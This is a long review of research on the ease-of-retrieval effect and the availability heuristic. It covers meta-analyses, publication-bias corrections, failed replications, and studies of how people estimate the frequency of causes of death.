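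Men with a family history of heart disease based their judgements on the content of what they recalled. Their average rating of their own risk rose from 4.6 to more than 5 when they recalled eight risky habits instead of three, and fell from more than 5 to 3.8 when they recalled eight protective habits instead of three. Rothman and Schwarz concluded that people are less likely to use ease of retrieval as a shortcut when the judgement matters to them and they are able to think it through.

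The men's plans to change their behaviour showed the same split. Among men who had recalled eight habits, those without a family history had little intention of changing after recalling risky habits (2.8) but much more after recalling protective ones. Men with a family history were keener to change after recalling risky habits than after recalling protective ones. A health campaign that asks people to list many of their bad habits could therefore reassure those who think the disease has nothing to do with them.

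Men with a family history who recalled three risky habits felt less vulnerable than those who recalled three protective habits. Both ease of recall and content should have produced the opposite result, since the task was easy and the content was about risk. Chance might explain this, or perhaps worried men who had to name only three risky habits were relieved that the list was so short.

The researchers also could not assign men to have relatives with heart disease. Men with such relatives may have formed firm opinions by thinking about their risk many times, or may know more about its causes. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the few-versus-many effect is weaker among people with firm opinions or expertise, so firm opinions could explain the result as well as personal relevance could.

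### Other explanations for the reversal

These experiments make it hard to argue that people judge only by the number or quality of the examples they list, but they do not establish that the feeling of difficulty directly affects judgement. Researchers have proposed three other ways that asking for many examples could lower a rating, and each leads to different predictions.

People may also judge by thoughts they were not asked to produce. Tormala and colleagues (2007), in *Ease of retrieval effects in social judgement*, suggest that when people struggle to produce the requested kind of thought, they are more likely to come up with the opposite kind. A woman looking for a twelfth occasion on which she stood up for herself may remember several on which she gave in. Her lower rating of her own assertiveness would then reflect everything that came to mind, including the occasions she did not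 write down. Tormala and colleagues found that people who had to produce many thoughts did have more of these contrary ones, which accounted for part of the effect.

If contrary thoughts fully explained the reversal, it would be an effect of content after all. This explanation fits the yoked experiment well, because readers who aren't searching for anything have no reason to think of contrary arguments. But it doesn't fit the music experiment well, because a student who remembered giving in should still have rated herself lower, even if she blamed the music for her difficulty. It also doesn't explain why frowning matters when everyone recalls six examples, unless frowning itself brings contrary memories to mind.

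Zakary Tormala, Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol proposed another explanation in 2002, that difficulty undermines people's confidence in their thoughts. Someone who has struggled to find seven arguments for public transport may suspect that the arguments are weak, and so give them less weight. This account fits the music experiment, since people who can blame the music have no reason to doubt their thoughts. It fits the facial-expression experiment for the same reason.

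The confidence account has trouble explaining a full reversal, in which students who list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rate themselves as less assertive than students who list twelve examples of their timidity. A student who doubts her examples should give them little weight, which would leave her rating roughly where it would have been without them. But the samples in the assertiveness experiments were too small to establish that ratings crossed over rather than just converged.

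Rothman and Schwarz expect people who think carefully to set aside the feeling of ease and examine the content. Under the confidence account, Tormala, Petty and Briñol instead expect ease to have a larger effect on these people, because people have to reflect on their thoughts to notice whether they trust them. There are results supporting each prediction. Schwarz describes an experiment by Wänke and Bless in which the same argument was more persuasive when cues made it easier to remember, but only among people who were strongly motivated to think about it.

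Weingarten and Hutchinson's analysis doesn't settle the dispute. Across the studies they collected, the effect was slightly larger when people had a greater personal stake in the subject, as the confidence account predicts. But it was smaller when experimenters encouraged careful thought in other ways, such as giving people a reason to be accurate or putting them in a sad mood, as Rothman and Schwarz's account predicts. This may be partly because "involvement" includes things as different as having a parent with heart disease and enjoying difficult problems.

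Ease of recall may affect judgement through confidence, however. When recall feels hard, a person may trust the results less and adjust the judgement accordingly. Schwarz similarly argues that a loss of confidence is one of several conclusions people can draw from difficulty.

The remaining possibility is that experimenters create the effect by asking participants how hard recall was. Many studies include a question such as "How difficult was it to find the examples?" The psychologist Ulrich Kühnen argued in 2010 that putting this question before the main judgement produces a *demand effect*, meaning that participants work out what the experimenter expects and respond accordingly. Someone who has just reported that it was hard to think of assertive acts may guess that they are expected to rate themselves as less assertive.

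If Kühnen is right, the effect should be large when the question about difficulty comes before the judgement, and small or absent when it comes after. Weingarten and Hutchinson found only a small, non-significant difference between the two kinds of study. This is reasonable evidence that the question does not produce the whole effect, but the studies also differed in other respects. They still recommend asking about difficulty after the judgement, and testing the order directly within one experiment. Their finding is also a slight problem for the view that people use the feeling of difficulty itself, since asking about it should draw people's attention to it and make them rely on it more.

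### How much of the effect passes through the feeling?

Weingarten and Hutchinson also found that, in experiments modelled on the original one, people's own ratings of difficulty could explain about half of the effect of the number of examples requested. The other half worked in the same direction, with longer lists still lowering judgements among people who reported the same difficulty. The extra examples can't be the cause, because they should raise judgements. Contrary thoughts could be responsible, as could a loss of confidence that people do not experience as difficulty.

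Both halves are uncertain, though. Most studies measured felt ease with only one or two questions, and this imprecision makes it seem less influential than it is. But people who think highly of their assertiveness may report that every task was easy, which would make felt ease seem more influential than it is. Weingarten and Hutchinson adjusted for plausible amounts of both errors and found that felt ease accounted for a smaller share of the effect.

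A more basic problem is that the experiments are small. Leaving out the very largest, Weingarten and Hutchinson counted an average of 25 people per group in experiments of the original kind. With groups that small, an experimenter would have only a 45 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) attributes the published successes entirely to publication bias.

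## Has the ease-of-retrieval effect held up in replications?

Most few-versus-many experiments are too small to show on their own whether the effect is real, so the debate has centred on Weingarten and Hutchinson's 2018 meta-analysis. They searched for experiments up to April 2014 and asked 92 researchers for missing figures and unpublished results, and 64 of them replied. The final set of 142 papers contained 263 studies, which produced 582 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions.

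The most important effect sizes are the 298 from what they call the standard task, in which people list few or many examples of something and then judge it, and the experimenter does nothing to weaken the effect. A positive effect size means that people who listed few examples leaned further towards what the examples suggested than people who listed many. The average was *r* = 0.25, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, and 91 per cent of the results were positive. For another 156 effect sizes, experimenters altered the task in ways they expected to shrink or reverse the effect, and the average was −0.18.

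The remaining 128 effect sizes concern judgements only indirectly related to what people recalled. In one experiment, people listed reasons for thinking well or badly of New York and then judged how far away the city felt. In the 92 cases where experimenters had not tried to weaken the effect, the average effect was about the same size as in the standard task (*r* = 0.26), but felt ease explained very little of it. Even in the standard task, ratings of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect on average, and they explained more than all other influences combined in only 47 per cent of the results.

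As the theory predicts, the effect was weaker when people had firm opinions, thought carefully or could blame something irrelevant for the difficulty of recall. It was stronger among people who tend to trust their feelings.

Two other findings fit the theory less well. Experiments with a bigger gap between the short and long lists, such as two items against ten, did not produce a clearly bigger effect. This counts only slightly against the theory, since experimenters usually choose their numbers to make one list feel easy and the other hard, whatever the gap. Weingarten and Hutchinson also expected the effect to be stronger when people recalled and judged things about themselves, because a feeling about one's own memory seems most informative about oneself, but in the standard task it was weaker.

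### Correcting for unpublished results

Unpublished studies had smaller effects than published ones, which suggests publication bias. The published results also suggested it, because few small experiments had low results. Results from small experiments vary widely, but without bias they should fall evenly on both sides of the true effect.

Weingarten and Hutchinson corrected for this in several ways. *Trim-and-fill* estimates how many results are missing from the low side and adds imaginary ones to restore the balance. It added 88, which lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.16. Two other methods draw a line through the results and read off the effect that an infinitely large experiment would find:

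PET: effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (standard error)

PEESE: effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error measures how imprecise an experiment is. For a correlation, it is about 1/√(*N* − 3), or 0.15 for 50 people and 0.03 for 1,325. If small experiments get published only when they find large effects, the line slopes upwards as the standard error grows. The intercept *b*₀, the predicted effect when the standard error is zero, is the corrected estimate. It was 0.10 with PET and 0.19 with PEESE.

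PET tends to underestimate real effects, so researchers usually switch to PEESE if PET's estimate differs significantly from zero. Here it did (its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.03 to 0.17), so Weingarten and Hutchinson preferred PEESE's estimate of 0.19. They concluded that publication bias had inflated the effect by up to a third but was unlikely to have created it. For judgements one step removed from the recall, PET gave 0.02, and they accepted that the true effect there could be zero.

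### Large experiments

The largest test comes from a project in which David Yeager, Jon Krosnick and colleagues repeated 12 experiments with a nationally representative sample. According to Replication Index, 11 of them replicated, and the exception was the assertiveness experiment. It had about 1,325 participants and found no significant effect, *F*(1, 1323) = 1.31, *p* = 0.25. This statistic can be converted to a correlation:

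*r* = √(*F* / (*F* + 1323)) = √(1.31 / 1324.31) ≈ 0.03

The *F* value does not show the direction of the difference. Even if the difference was in the predicted direction, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval would be about 0.09, well below 0.19. The results were published in 2019, but Weingarten and Hutchinson already had an unpublished version. When they weighted each experiment strictly by its precision, the uncorrected average for the standard task fell from 0.25 to 0.14, mainly because of these data.

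*Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, 2021) reports four experiments. The last, which was preregistered, repeated the assertiveness study with 661 people and also failed to replicate the effect, *F*(1, 657) = 1.34, *p* = 0.25. By the same conversion, the observed effect is about 0.05, and the upper end of the interval is 0.12. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.19 more than 99 times in 100, and one of 0.10 about 73 times in 100.

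Their other three experiments concerned eyewitnesses, whose confidence can influence how much weight others give to their evidence. In one, 343 people identified someone and then gave fewer or more reasons for their choice. If ease matters, a witness who struggles to find the last few reasons should become less sure. In the other two, 350 and 312 people described fewer or more instances of having a weak or a strong memory. The number they had to produce did not affect their confidence, or related judgements such as how good they thought their view had been.

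In three of the four experiments, people who had to produce more did find the task harder, but their judgements did not change. A common defence of a failed replication is that the manipulation did not work, so the theory was never tested. That defence does not apply to these three experiments.

Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found the same thing in two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total. *Evaluative conditioning* is a change in how much people like something after they see it alongside pleasant or unpleasant things. In the first experiment, 130 people saw four invented brand logos, each paired with four positive and four negative words. They then had to recall either one or four of each brand's words (only positive words for two brands, only negative words for the other two) and rate the brand on a seven-point scale.

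People who had to recall four words rated the task as much harder than people who had to recall one (*d* = 1.00). People liked a brand more after trying to recall its positive words than after trying to recall its negative ones. The number of words they had to recall did not significantly change this difference in liking, though the small change was in the predicted direction. In the second experiment, with 261 people, each brand appeared with six positive or six negative words, and people had to recall either one or all six. The gap in felt ease was larger (*d* = 1.61), but this time there was no sign of an effect on liking.

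A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too weak to find one. A *Bayes factor* helps to distinguish these possibilities by comparing how well the data fit each hypothesis. In the first experiment, the data were about three times as likely if ease had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence for no effect. In the second, they were about ten times as likely, which is strong evidence.

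Ingendahl and colleagues suggest why ease might not matter here. The naive theory behind the effect is that difficulty means there are few examples to find. Someone who has just seen a fixed list of words knows that the difficulty comes from forgetting, and has no reason to attribute it to the brand. Recall was also hard for nearly everyone in the first experiment, so the "easy" group may not have found it very easy. Neither point applies to the two large assertiveness replications, in which people searched memories of their own lives for examples, as the students in the original study had.

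In both experiments, participants who *reported* that recall was easy were more influenced by the words. In the second experiment, this association fell just short of significance after the researchers controlled for how well each person remembered the words. People who paid more attention probably remembered more, found recall easier and were more affected by the pairings. Abdulla and Woods found a similar association in three experiments with single adults. People who had more difficulty recalling romantic successes expected less success in future. The analysis controlled for age and for how attractive people thought they were as partners. But Abdulla and Woods relied on how difficult people happened to find the task, so their evidence cannot replace an experiment that makes recall harder for people chosen at random.

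A recent experiment did find the effect in some participants. Auger, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds*, asked people to list either three or nine occasions in the past month when someone close to them had understood them. Those in a relationship wrote about their partner, and single people wrote about a close friend. After exclusions, 359 people remained. Listing nine occasions was harder, and people who listed nine for a friend felt less understood than those who listed three (7.7 against 8.3 on a nine-point scale). They also saw the friendship as less central to who they were. Among people who wrote about a partner, the number listed made no difference to either judgement.

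The researchers had predicted the effect for both friends and partners but found it only for friends, in a sample of about 100 people. Feelings of being understood rose in both groups between a questionnaire two days earlier and the end of the experiment. They rose less after the hard task, so the result doesn't show that difficulty made people feel misunderstood.

### Schimmack's reanalysis

A meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias still disagreed with the large replications. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, argued in 2021 on his blog, Replication Index, that this was because the correction had not gone far enough. He first ran the same two regressions on the 2018 data. When he counted every effect size equally, he got 0.12 from PET and 0.22 from PEESE, close to the original figures.

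He then noticed that seven of the effect sizes came from groups of fewer than ten people. Six of them came from a single dissertation on 198 children, which reported its results separately by age and topic, so one unsuccessful study of reasonable size had entered the analysis as six tiny ones. This distorts the correction, because tiny studies with low results are the ones publication bias removes. Adding six of them makes the bias look milder, flattens the line and raises the intercept. Tiny studies also have very large standard errors, which put them at the far end of the line and give them more leverage over its slope.

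Schimmack then weighted each effect size by its sample size, as is common in meta-analysis. PET's estimate fell to 0.006, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05. Because the interval includes zero, the usual rule is to keep this estimate and ignore PEESE. The change in weighting therefore reduced the corrected effect from 0.19 to almost zero. Schimmack conceded that a few large samples now strongly influenced the regression line, and that the results still varied more than chance alone would produce.

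To deal with that, Schimmack assembled a new set of data. He took only published articles, added those that had appeared since 2014, and recorded one result per study, the test on which its claim about ease of retrieval depended. Before correction, the average effect was 0.34. PET reduced it to 0.02 without weighting and −0.02 with it, and publication bias now accounted for all the variation between studies. He left out unpublished studies because the 2018 search had found many of them and the bias remained, so a correction was necessary in any case. Leaving them out would be a serious flaw in a plain average, and it means that his estimate depends entirely on the correction being right.

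His last analysis used the *z-curve*, which examines the distribution of significant results instead of comparing large studies with small ones. It converts each result to a *z*-score, and scores above 1.96 count as significant. Studies with a good chance of detecting a real effect produce many scores well above 1.96, while the significant scores from studies with little chance cluster just above it. The method uses this distribution to estimate what proportion of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have been significant.

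The z-scores clustered just above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. The expected rate of significant results was estimated at 8 per cent, whereas 83 per cent of the 128 published studies had significant results. If there were no effect, 5 per cent of results would be significant by luck, so 8 per cent implies that most of these studies had almost no chance of detecting an effect.

A formula by the statistician Branko Sorić turns this into the largest share of significant results that could be false positives:

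maximum share = (1/0.08 − 1) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.61

Schimmack concluded that there is no credible evidence for the effect, but his own figures are less severe. If the estimated discovery rate of 8 per cent is right, at most 61 per cent of the significant results are false positives, so at least 39 per cent reflect a real effect of some size. That maximum is very sensitive to the estimate, though, and a discovery rate of 5 per cent would raise it to 100 per cent.

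Schimmack also reviewed the small studies that had repeated the assertiveness experiment between 1991 and 2016. Most reported success, but none had a *p*-value below 0.005, and one found an effect of *d* = 1.15 with 20 people. Chance should make the results of independent experiments vary a good deal, with some far more convincing than others. These results varied less than expected, which suggests that researchers had selected them. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman had taken researchers' ability to reverse the effect as well as produce it as a sign that they understood it. But if only successful predictions are published, published reversals are no stronger evidence than published demonstrations of the effect itself.

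### Why the corrections disagree

Four years later, Schimmack co-authored an analysis that points the other way. *Z-Curve Plot* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025) used the 298 standard-task effect sizes from 2018 to illustrate a new graph for detecting publication bias. It found extreme evidence of bias and, after allowing for it, extreme evidence of an effect, averaging 0.17 (interval 0.13 to 0.21). Of the results, 45 per cent were significant, against an expected 18 per cent. The expected rate implies that at most 24 per cent of the significant results are false positives.

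Their method, *robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, fits many models that differ in whether they include an effect and in what kind of bias, if any, they assume. It then averages the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that fit the data better, so the result does not rely on one account of how bias works. The models include PET and PEESE, as well as *selection models*, which estimate how much less likely a result is to be published if it is not significant or runs in the wrong direction.

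The full output in Bartoš (2025), *Z-Curve Publication Bias Diagnostics*, shows that 0.17 is a correlation. The paper labels it as a difference between averages, but a difference of 0.17 would be an effect about half as large. Compared with clearly significant results, those in the expected direction that fell clearly short of significance were about 27 per cent as likely to appear, and those in the wrong direction about 10 per cent as likely. PET and PEESE received almost no weight because models in which researchers select by significance fitted far better.

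The estimates disagree mainly because PET assumes that bias grows steadily as experiments get smaller, while selection models assume that it begins at the threshold for significance. These data have few results just below the threshold and many just above it, which looks like selection at a threshold. With PET, other differences between small and large studies can also look like bias. Here, the largest experiments all tested self-rated assertiveness in the general public. If that judgement is unusually hard to shift, a regression line that depends heavily on those experiments will give too low an estimate for everything else.

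| Data | Method | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 298 effect sizes | No correction | 0.25 |
| 298 effect sizes | Trim-and-fill | 0.16 |
| 298 effect sizes | PET, original analysis | 0.10 |
| 298 effect sizes | PEESE, original analysis | 0.19 |
| 298 effect sizes | PET, weighted by sample size | 0.01 |
| 298 effect sizes | Robust Bayesian | 0.17 |
| One test from each published study | PET, weighted by sample size | −0.02 |

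The 2025 estimate uses the 2018 coding, in which one experiment could supply several effect sizes, including the fragments of the children's study. Schimmack himself had identified this weakness. Breaking experiments into parts lowers the proportion of significant results, which may partly explain why it was 45 per cent here and 83 per cent in the recoded data. If so, the selection models underestimated the bias and corrected too little. On the other hand, Bartoš and Schimmack warn that corrections often underestimate an effect when researchers have also tried several analyses until one gave a significant result. None of these publications applies the 2025 method to the recoded data, which would show how much of the gap is due to coding.

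An average of 0.17 is also compatible with the failed replications. The 2025 analysis estimated that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If they follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent lie between −0.08 and 0.42, and about one in ten is zero or negative, which could include the effect for assertiveness.

### Which judgements might move?

Replication Index suggests why assertiveness might be a poor choice. People have had years to form a view of their own character, and their answers change little from one occasion to the next, so a few minutes of difficult recall has little room to alter them. Schimmack looked instead for studies with unusually strong evidence and found 36 with *p*-values below 0.005. Three papers stood out, each with three consistent experiments:

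- Recalling a few low-priced products made people rate a shop as cheaper than recalling many did.
- In experiments on travel, people read about destinations in England and later recalled few or many of the details, which affected how much they would pay for a trip.
- People who had to recall many facts about an event such as New Year's Eve rated their memory of it as worse than people who had to recall a few.

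Few people have a settled opinion about how cheap a shop is or what a trip they have only read about is worth. The 2018 findings that the effect is weaker for judgements about oneself and among people with firm opinions support this explanation. The difference between friends and partners in the experiment by Auger and colleagues might fit it too, since the couples had been together for 11 years on average and may have had a good idea of how well their partner understood them.

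Other results count against it. Ingendahl and colleagues used invented brands, so nobody had a prior opinion of them, yet difficulty did not change how much people liked them. The eyewitnesses' confidence did not change either, although they were judging their memory of something they had just seen, which is close to rating one's memory of New Year's Eve. Schimmack also picked out the three papers after seeing their results. Any large collection of studies will contain a few that look impressive by luck, and he estimated that only 47 per cent of the 36 would succeed again with samples of the same size. Five of the 36 came from the research group of Lawrence Sanna, who has since retracted eight articles.

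There is therefore little reason to believe that the effect occurs in ratings of one's own character, the judgement that made it famous. Two experiments with about 2,000 people in total found no effect, and any effect they missed is probably smaller than *r* = 0.1. There is no good reason to expect it in eyewitness confidence either. For judgements on which people have little to go on, such as whether a shop is cheap, an effect of 0.1 to 0.2 is plausible but unproven. An experiment needs about 130 people in each group, roughly five times the average in this literature, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.17.

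These failures concern cases in which the feeling of difficulty and the examples people recall would lead to opposite judgements. They do not undermine the experiment with famous names, in which ease and content supported the same judgement.

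## How do remembered cases become estimates of frequency and risk?

When people judge how many others die of something, they draw on years of news, gossip and funerals, which no experimenter controls. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) compared such judgements with official statistics for the United States. In one experiment, 74 people recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. The researchers gave each person one true figure to start from, either 50,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 by electrocution.

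The estimates rose with the true numbers, but far too slowly. These are typical answers from the people who started from the road-accident figure:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
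| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The estimates are geometric means, which keep a few very large guesses from dominating the average. People in this group overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 Americans a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this the *primary bias*.

They called errors that the primary bias leaves unexplained *secondary bias*. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the estimate for tornadoes was five times higher. Homicide and accidental falls were also about equally common, but the estimate for homicide was more than three times higher. The two groups had different starting figures, but their errors across causes were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.91).

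Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that press coverage biased people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur. In 184 days of the local newspaper, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, they counted 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was the more common of the two. They found no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The number of deaths the paper reported was the best single predictor of the secondary bias in people's estimates.

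But they also thought that students might know few people who had died of stroke or diabetes, because students and their friends are young. Some people may also have judged how dangerous each cause of death is to a person who gets it, instead of how many people it kills. Smallpox vaccination killed eight people a year and smallpox killed none, but someone judging this way would rank smallpox higher.

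Warning people about these influences made little difference. In one follow-up, 29 students heard how publicity and memorable cases distort estimates, then tried to improve on earlier answers to 19 badly misjudged comparisons. On average, 54 per cent of them came closer to the truth than the earlier answers, compared with 52 per cent of the 27 students who heard no explanation.

### Do people overestimate dramatic deaths?

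Textbooks often cite the 1978 study as proof that sensational news makes people overestimate sensational dangers. Lichtenstein and colleagues based that conclusion on which causes lay above and below a fitted curve, without testing whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed reliably. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the 1978 data and on the only two later studies that had measured both estimates and media coverage for the same causes. These were the German study by Hertwig and colleagues and a Swiss study by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), *How Do People Judge Risks*.

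Pachur used remarks by the original researchers to classify 22 of the 41 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. He then ranked all the causes by death toll, media coverage and people's estimates. In all three countries, dramatic causes ranked higher in media coverage than in death toll. Across the studies, the gap between dramatic and undramatic causes was about ten places.

In people's estimates, the gap was only about one place. The 1978 data supported the textbook pattern, with a Bayes factor of about 8, but the data in each of the other two studies were nearly five times as likely if there was no such pattern. Combining the three studies gave a Bayes factor of about 7 against it. Pachur also found eight datasets that contained estimates but no measure of media coverage, and most of them did not show the pattern either.

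This is good evidence that the textbook claim is too strong. However, two of the three main datasets came from Pachur's own research group, and all three average over people, so they could hide individuals whom the news does sway. Ranks also don't reflect the size of an error. A person who thinks that tornadoes kill 688 people instead of 90 but puts every cause in the right order would count as perfectly accurate, so the analysis does not test the primary bias. It also leaves open whether the news affects how much people worry.

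### Counting, speed and a flattened sense of frequency

If people do not simply echo the news, they must get their estimates from something else. Hertwig and colleagues turned Tversky and Kahneman's idea of thinking of cases among acquaintances into a definite procedure, *availability by recall*. A person thinks of relatives, friends and acquaintances who died of each cause and judges the cause with more cases to be the more common. For a group of people choosing between causes A and B, the prediction is:

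share choosing A = cases of A recalled / (cases of A recalled + cases of B recalled)

A person might instead go by how quickly a case comes to mind. Abdulla and Woods describe a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists MacLeod and Campbell timed people as they recalled experiencing a particular event, such as a mutual attraction. The longer people took, the less likely they thought the event was to happen to them in the next six months. This fits the idea that people use speed of recall as a cue, but people who experience something often will both recall it faster and have good reason to expect it again.

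The third possibility is the regressed-frequencies account that Sedlmeier and colleagues had applied to letters, in which people need no particular cases. Some memory researchers believe that the mind registers how often things happen whenever it attends to them. The record is roughly accurate, but errors in processing pull it towards the average. Hertwig and colleagues estimated from older data on students' judgements of diseases that the pull is about 10 per cent, much weaker than for letters:

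sensed frequency = actual − 0.1 × (actual − average)

Suppose a student in Basel is asked whether diabetes or road accidents kill more people in Switzerland. The student remembers two acquaintances who died on the road and one great-uncle who died of diabetes. If the student judges by the number of deaths remembered, road accidents lead by two to one. If the student judges by how quickly a death comes to mind, road accidents also lead if a road death takes two seconds to recall and the great-uncle's takes ten.

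A flattened sense of frequency favours the other answer. In the Swiss study's figures, diabetes killed about 1,633 people a year and road accidents 554, and the average for all 41 causes was 2,777:

diabetes: 1,633 − 0.1 × (1,633 − 2,777) ≈ 1,747

road accidents: 554 − 0.1 × (554 − 2,777) ≈ 776

If people choose in proportion to these values, 1,747 / (1,747 + 776), or 69 per cent, should pick diabetes.

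The 85 students in the Swiss study recalled an average of 0.29 people they knew who had died of diabetes and 1.92 who had died on the road. By the counting formula, only 0.29 / (0.29 + 1.92), or 13 per cent, should pick diabetes as the more common cause of death. The students' median estimates of the number of deaths were 120 for diabetes and 500 for road accidents, which is the wrong order, as counting predicts. The flattened sense of frequency cannot explain this mistake, because pulling two numbers towards the same average never reverses their order.

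One pair chosen to bring out the difference between the two accounts proves little. Hertwig and colleagues found that the accounts nearly tied over 736 pairs of causes of death, cancers and infectious diseases, but made different mistakes. Most people chose the less common item in 199 of the pairs, and counting correctly predicted this in 162 of them. But it also predicted that most people would choose wrongly in 74 pairs that most got right.

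In one of these studies, 80 students judged which of two diseases had more new cases each year, and the researchers compared each student's choices with the cases that student could recall. Many students knew nobody with either disease, so counting recalled cases could predict a choice for only 24 per cent of the pairs. For cancers, these predictions matched the students' choices 78 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for predictions that assumed people sense how common diseases are but underestimate the differences between them. For infections, both kinds of prediction matched about 62 per cent of the time.

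When Hertwig and colleagues looked only at pairs on which the accounts disagreed, counting best described 22 of the 31 students they could classify in the cancer group. A flattened sense of frequency best described 17 of 26 in the infection group, which makes sense because few students in Berlin know anyone who has had leprosy or cholera. They concluded that people switch strategies, and may fall back on a general sense of frequency when they can think of no cases.

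Speed did worse overall. The researchers measured it by how fast students recognised a disease's name and, in an earlier study, by how often German newspapers mentioned the disease. Neither measure captures how easily a person can recall someone who had the disease, so the results count against these two versions of the idea but do not test the felt ease of retrieval.

### Acquaintances, the news and dread

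The Swiss research tested whether cases from people's own lives matter more than cases from the media, and whether either matters more than fear. In one study, 33 students compared all 276 pairs of 24 cancers. They also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and rated each on qualities that make a risk feel dreadful, such as being certain to kill. In pairs where recall and dread each favoured one of the cancers, recall predicted 74 per cent of the students' answers and dread predicted 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

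The results changed when the researchers asked about money. The students imagined that each cancer killed one person a year and stated the most the government should spend to save that person. Recall and dread each predicted which of two cancers would get more money about 61 per cent of the time. Pachur and colleagues suggest that people draw on their feelings when they think about a single victim, but not when they are asked about annual deaths.

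The study with 85 students used the 41 causes from 1978 and found the same contrast. The students also reported cases they remembered from news, films and novels. Adding these to the cases from their own circles made predictions of their answers less accurate. On average, they recalled 80 homicides and no asthma deaths from the media, but 0.20 homicides and 0.15 asthma deaths from their own circles. Their median estimate was 50 deaths a year for both causes. If they had relied on the media, they should have put homicide far ahead. Still, asthma killed more than twice as many people in Switzerland as homicide, so the news may have raised the estimate for homicide somewhat.

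In the study of 41 causes, only 16 per cent of students were best described by a procedure that uses recall alone or dread alone. About 35 per cent were best described by one that relies on recalled cases and turns to dread only when recall gives a tie, and another 32 per cent by one that blends the two.

Judging risks by what happens to people one knows is reasonable. A family hears about every death among its members, whether from a plane crash or a heart attack, whereas editors choose deaths that will hold an audience. When students recalled more cases of one cancer than of another, that cancer was the deadlier one about 71 per cent of the time, while dread predicted the deadlier cancer no better than chance. But recalled cases distinguished only a quarter of the pairs of cancers, because most students knew few people who had died.

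These findings do not establish that recalled cases *cause* the estimates. The Swiss students reported cases after making their choices, and someone who has just chosen lung cancer may search harder for people who died of it. Estimates were still related to recall after the researchers allowed for actual death rates (*r* of about 0.5 in both studies), which rules out the simplest alternative, that both merely reflect those rates. A firmer test would change how many cases people bring to mind and see whether their estimates change too. The participants were also nearly all young and mostly women. Older people, who have lost more friends, may have many more cases to recall.

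### Is the flattening a bias at all?

Lichtenstein and colleagues considered two explanations for the primary bias. People may start from a middling number, such as the one the experimenter gave them, and adjust too little. The group that started from 50,000 gave higher estimates than the group that started from 1,000 for 34 of the 41 causes. Alternatively, people may recall about as many cases of a rare cause as of a common one, which would make estimates based on recall too similar. Hertwig and colleagues found evidence against the second explanation, since the number of deaths people recalled rose strongly with the true death rate (rank correlation of 0.77).

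They also proposed that much of the flattening is a statistical illusion. When two sets of numbers have a similar spread but match imperfectly, extreme values in one tend to go with less extreme values in the other. If causes are sorted by their true death tolls, the estimates for the rarest will therefore look too high. If the same data are sorted by people's estimates, the causes with the lowest estimates will tend to have killed more people than estimated, so people will seem to underestimate rare causes.

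Hertwig and colleagues plotted their own data both ways and found this reversal. The two plots were not perfect mirror images, so random error does not explain the whole pattern. A tendency to avoid very large numbers could explain the rest. The primary bias is weak evidence for the availability heuristic, because any process that produces noisy estimates could generate a similar pattern.

### Sampling extreme outcomes on purpose

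People might estimate frequency by counting the cases they remember, but this doesn't explain why some events come to mind more than others. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that dwelling on extreme events can be a sensible use of limited time. Their theory applies when someone is estimating how good or bad an option is on average and can imagine only a few of its possible outcomes.

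A driver who imagined outcomes strictly in proportion to their probability would hardly ever imagine a crash, and so would often ignore the outcome that matters most. It is more efficient to imagine important outcomes more often than they deserve and then give them less weight. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, state the rule as:

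*q*(*o*) ∝ *p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*) − *ū*|

Here *p*(*o*) is the true probability of outcome *o*, *u*(*o*) is its utility (how good or bad it is), *ū* is the average utility of all the outcomes, and *q*(*o*) is how often the person imagines *o*. In words, people imagine an outcome in proportion to its probability times its extremity. They then correct for this by giving each imagined outcome a weight of *w* = *p*(*o*) / *q*(*o*):

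estimate = Σ *w* *u*(*o*) / Σ *w*

Suppose a trip ends safely (utility 0) or, once in a thousand times, in a crash (utility −1). The average utility is −0.001, so a crash is 0.999 away from it and a safe trip 0.001 away:

crash: 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999

safe trip: 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999

The two products are equal, so half of the imagined trips end in a crash. The weights are then 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 for a crash and 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 for a safe trip. If the driver imagines one of each, the estimate is −0.002 / 2 = −0.001, which is exactly right.

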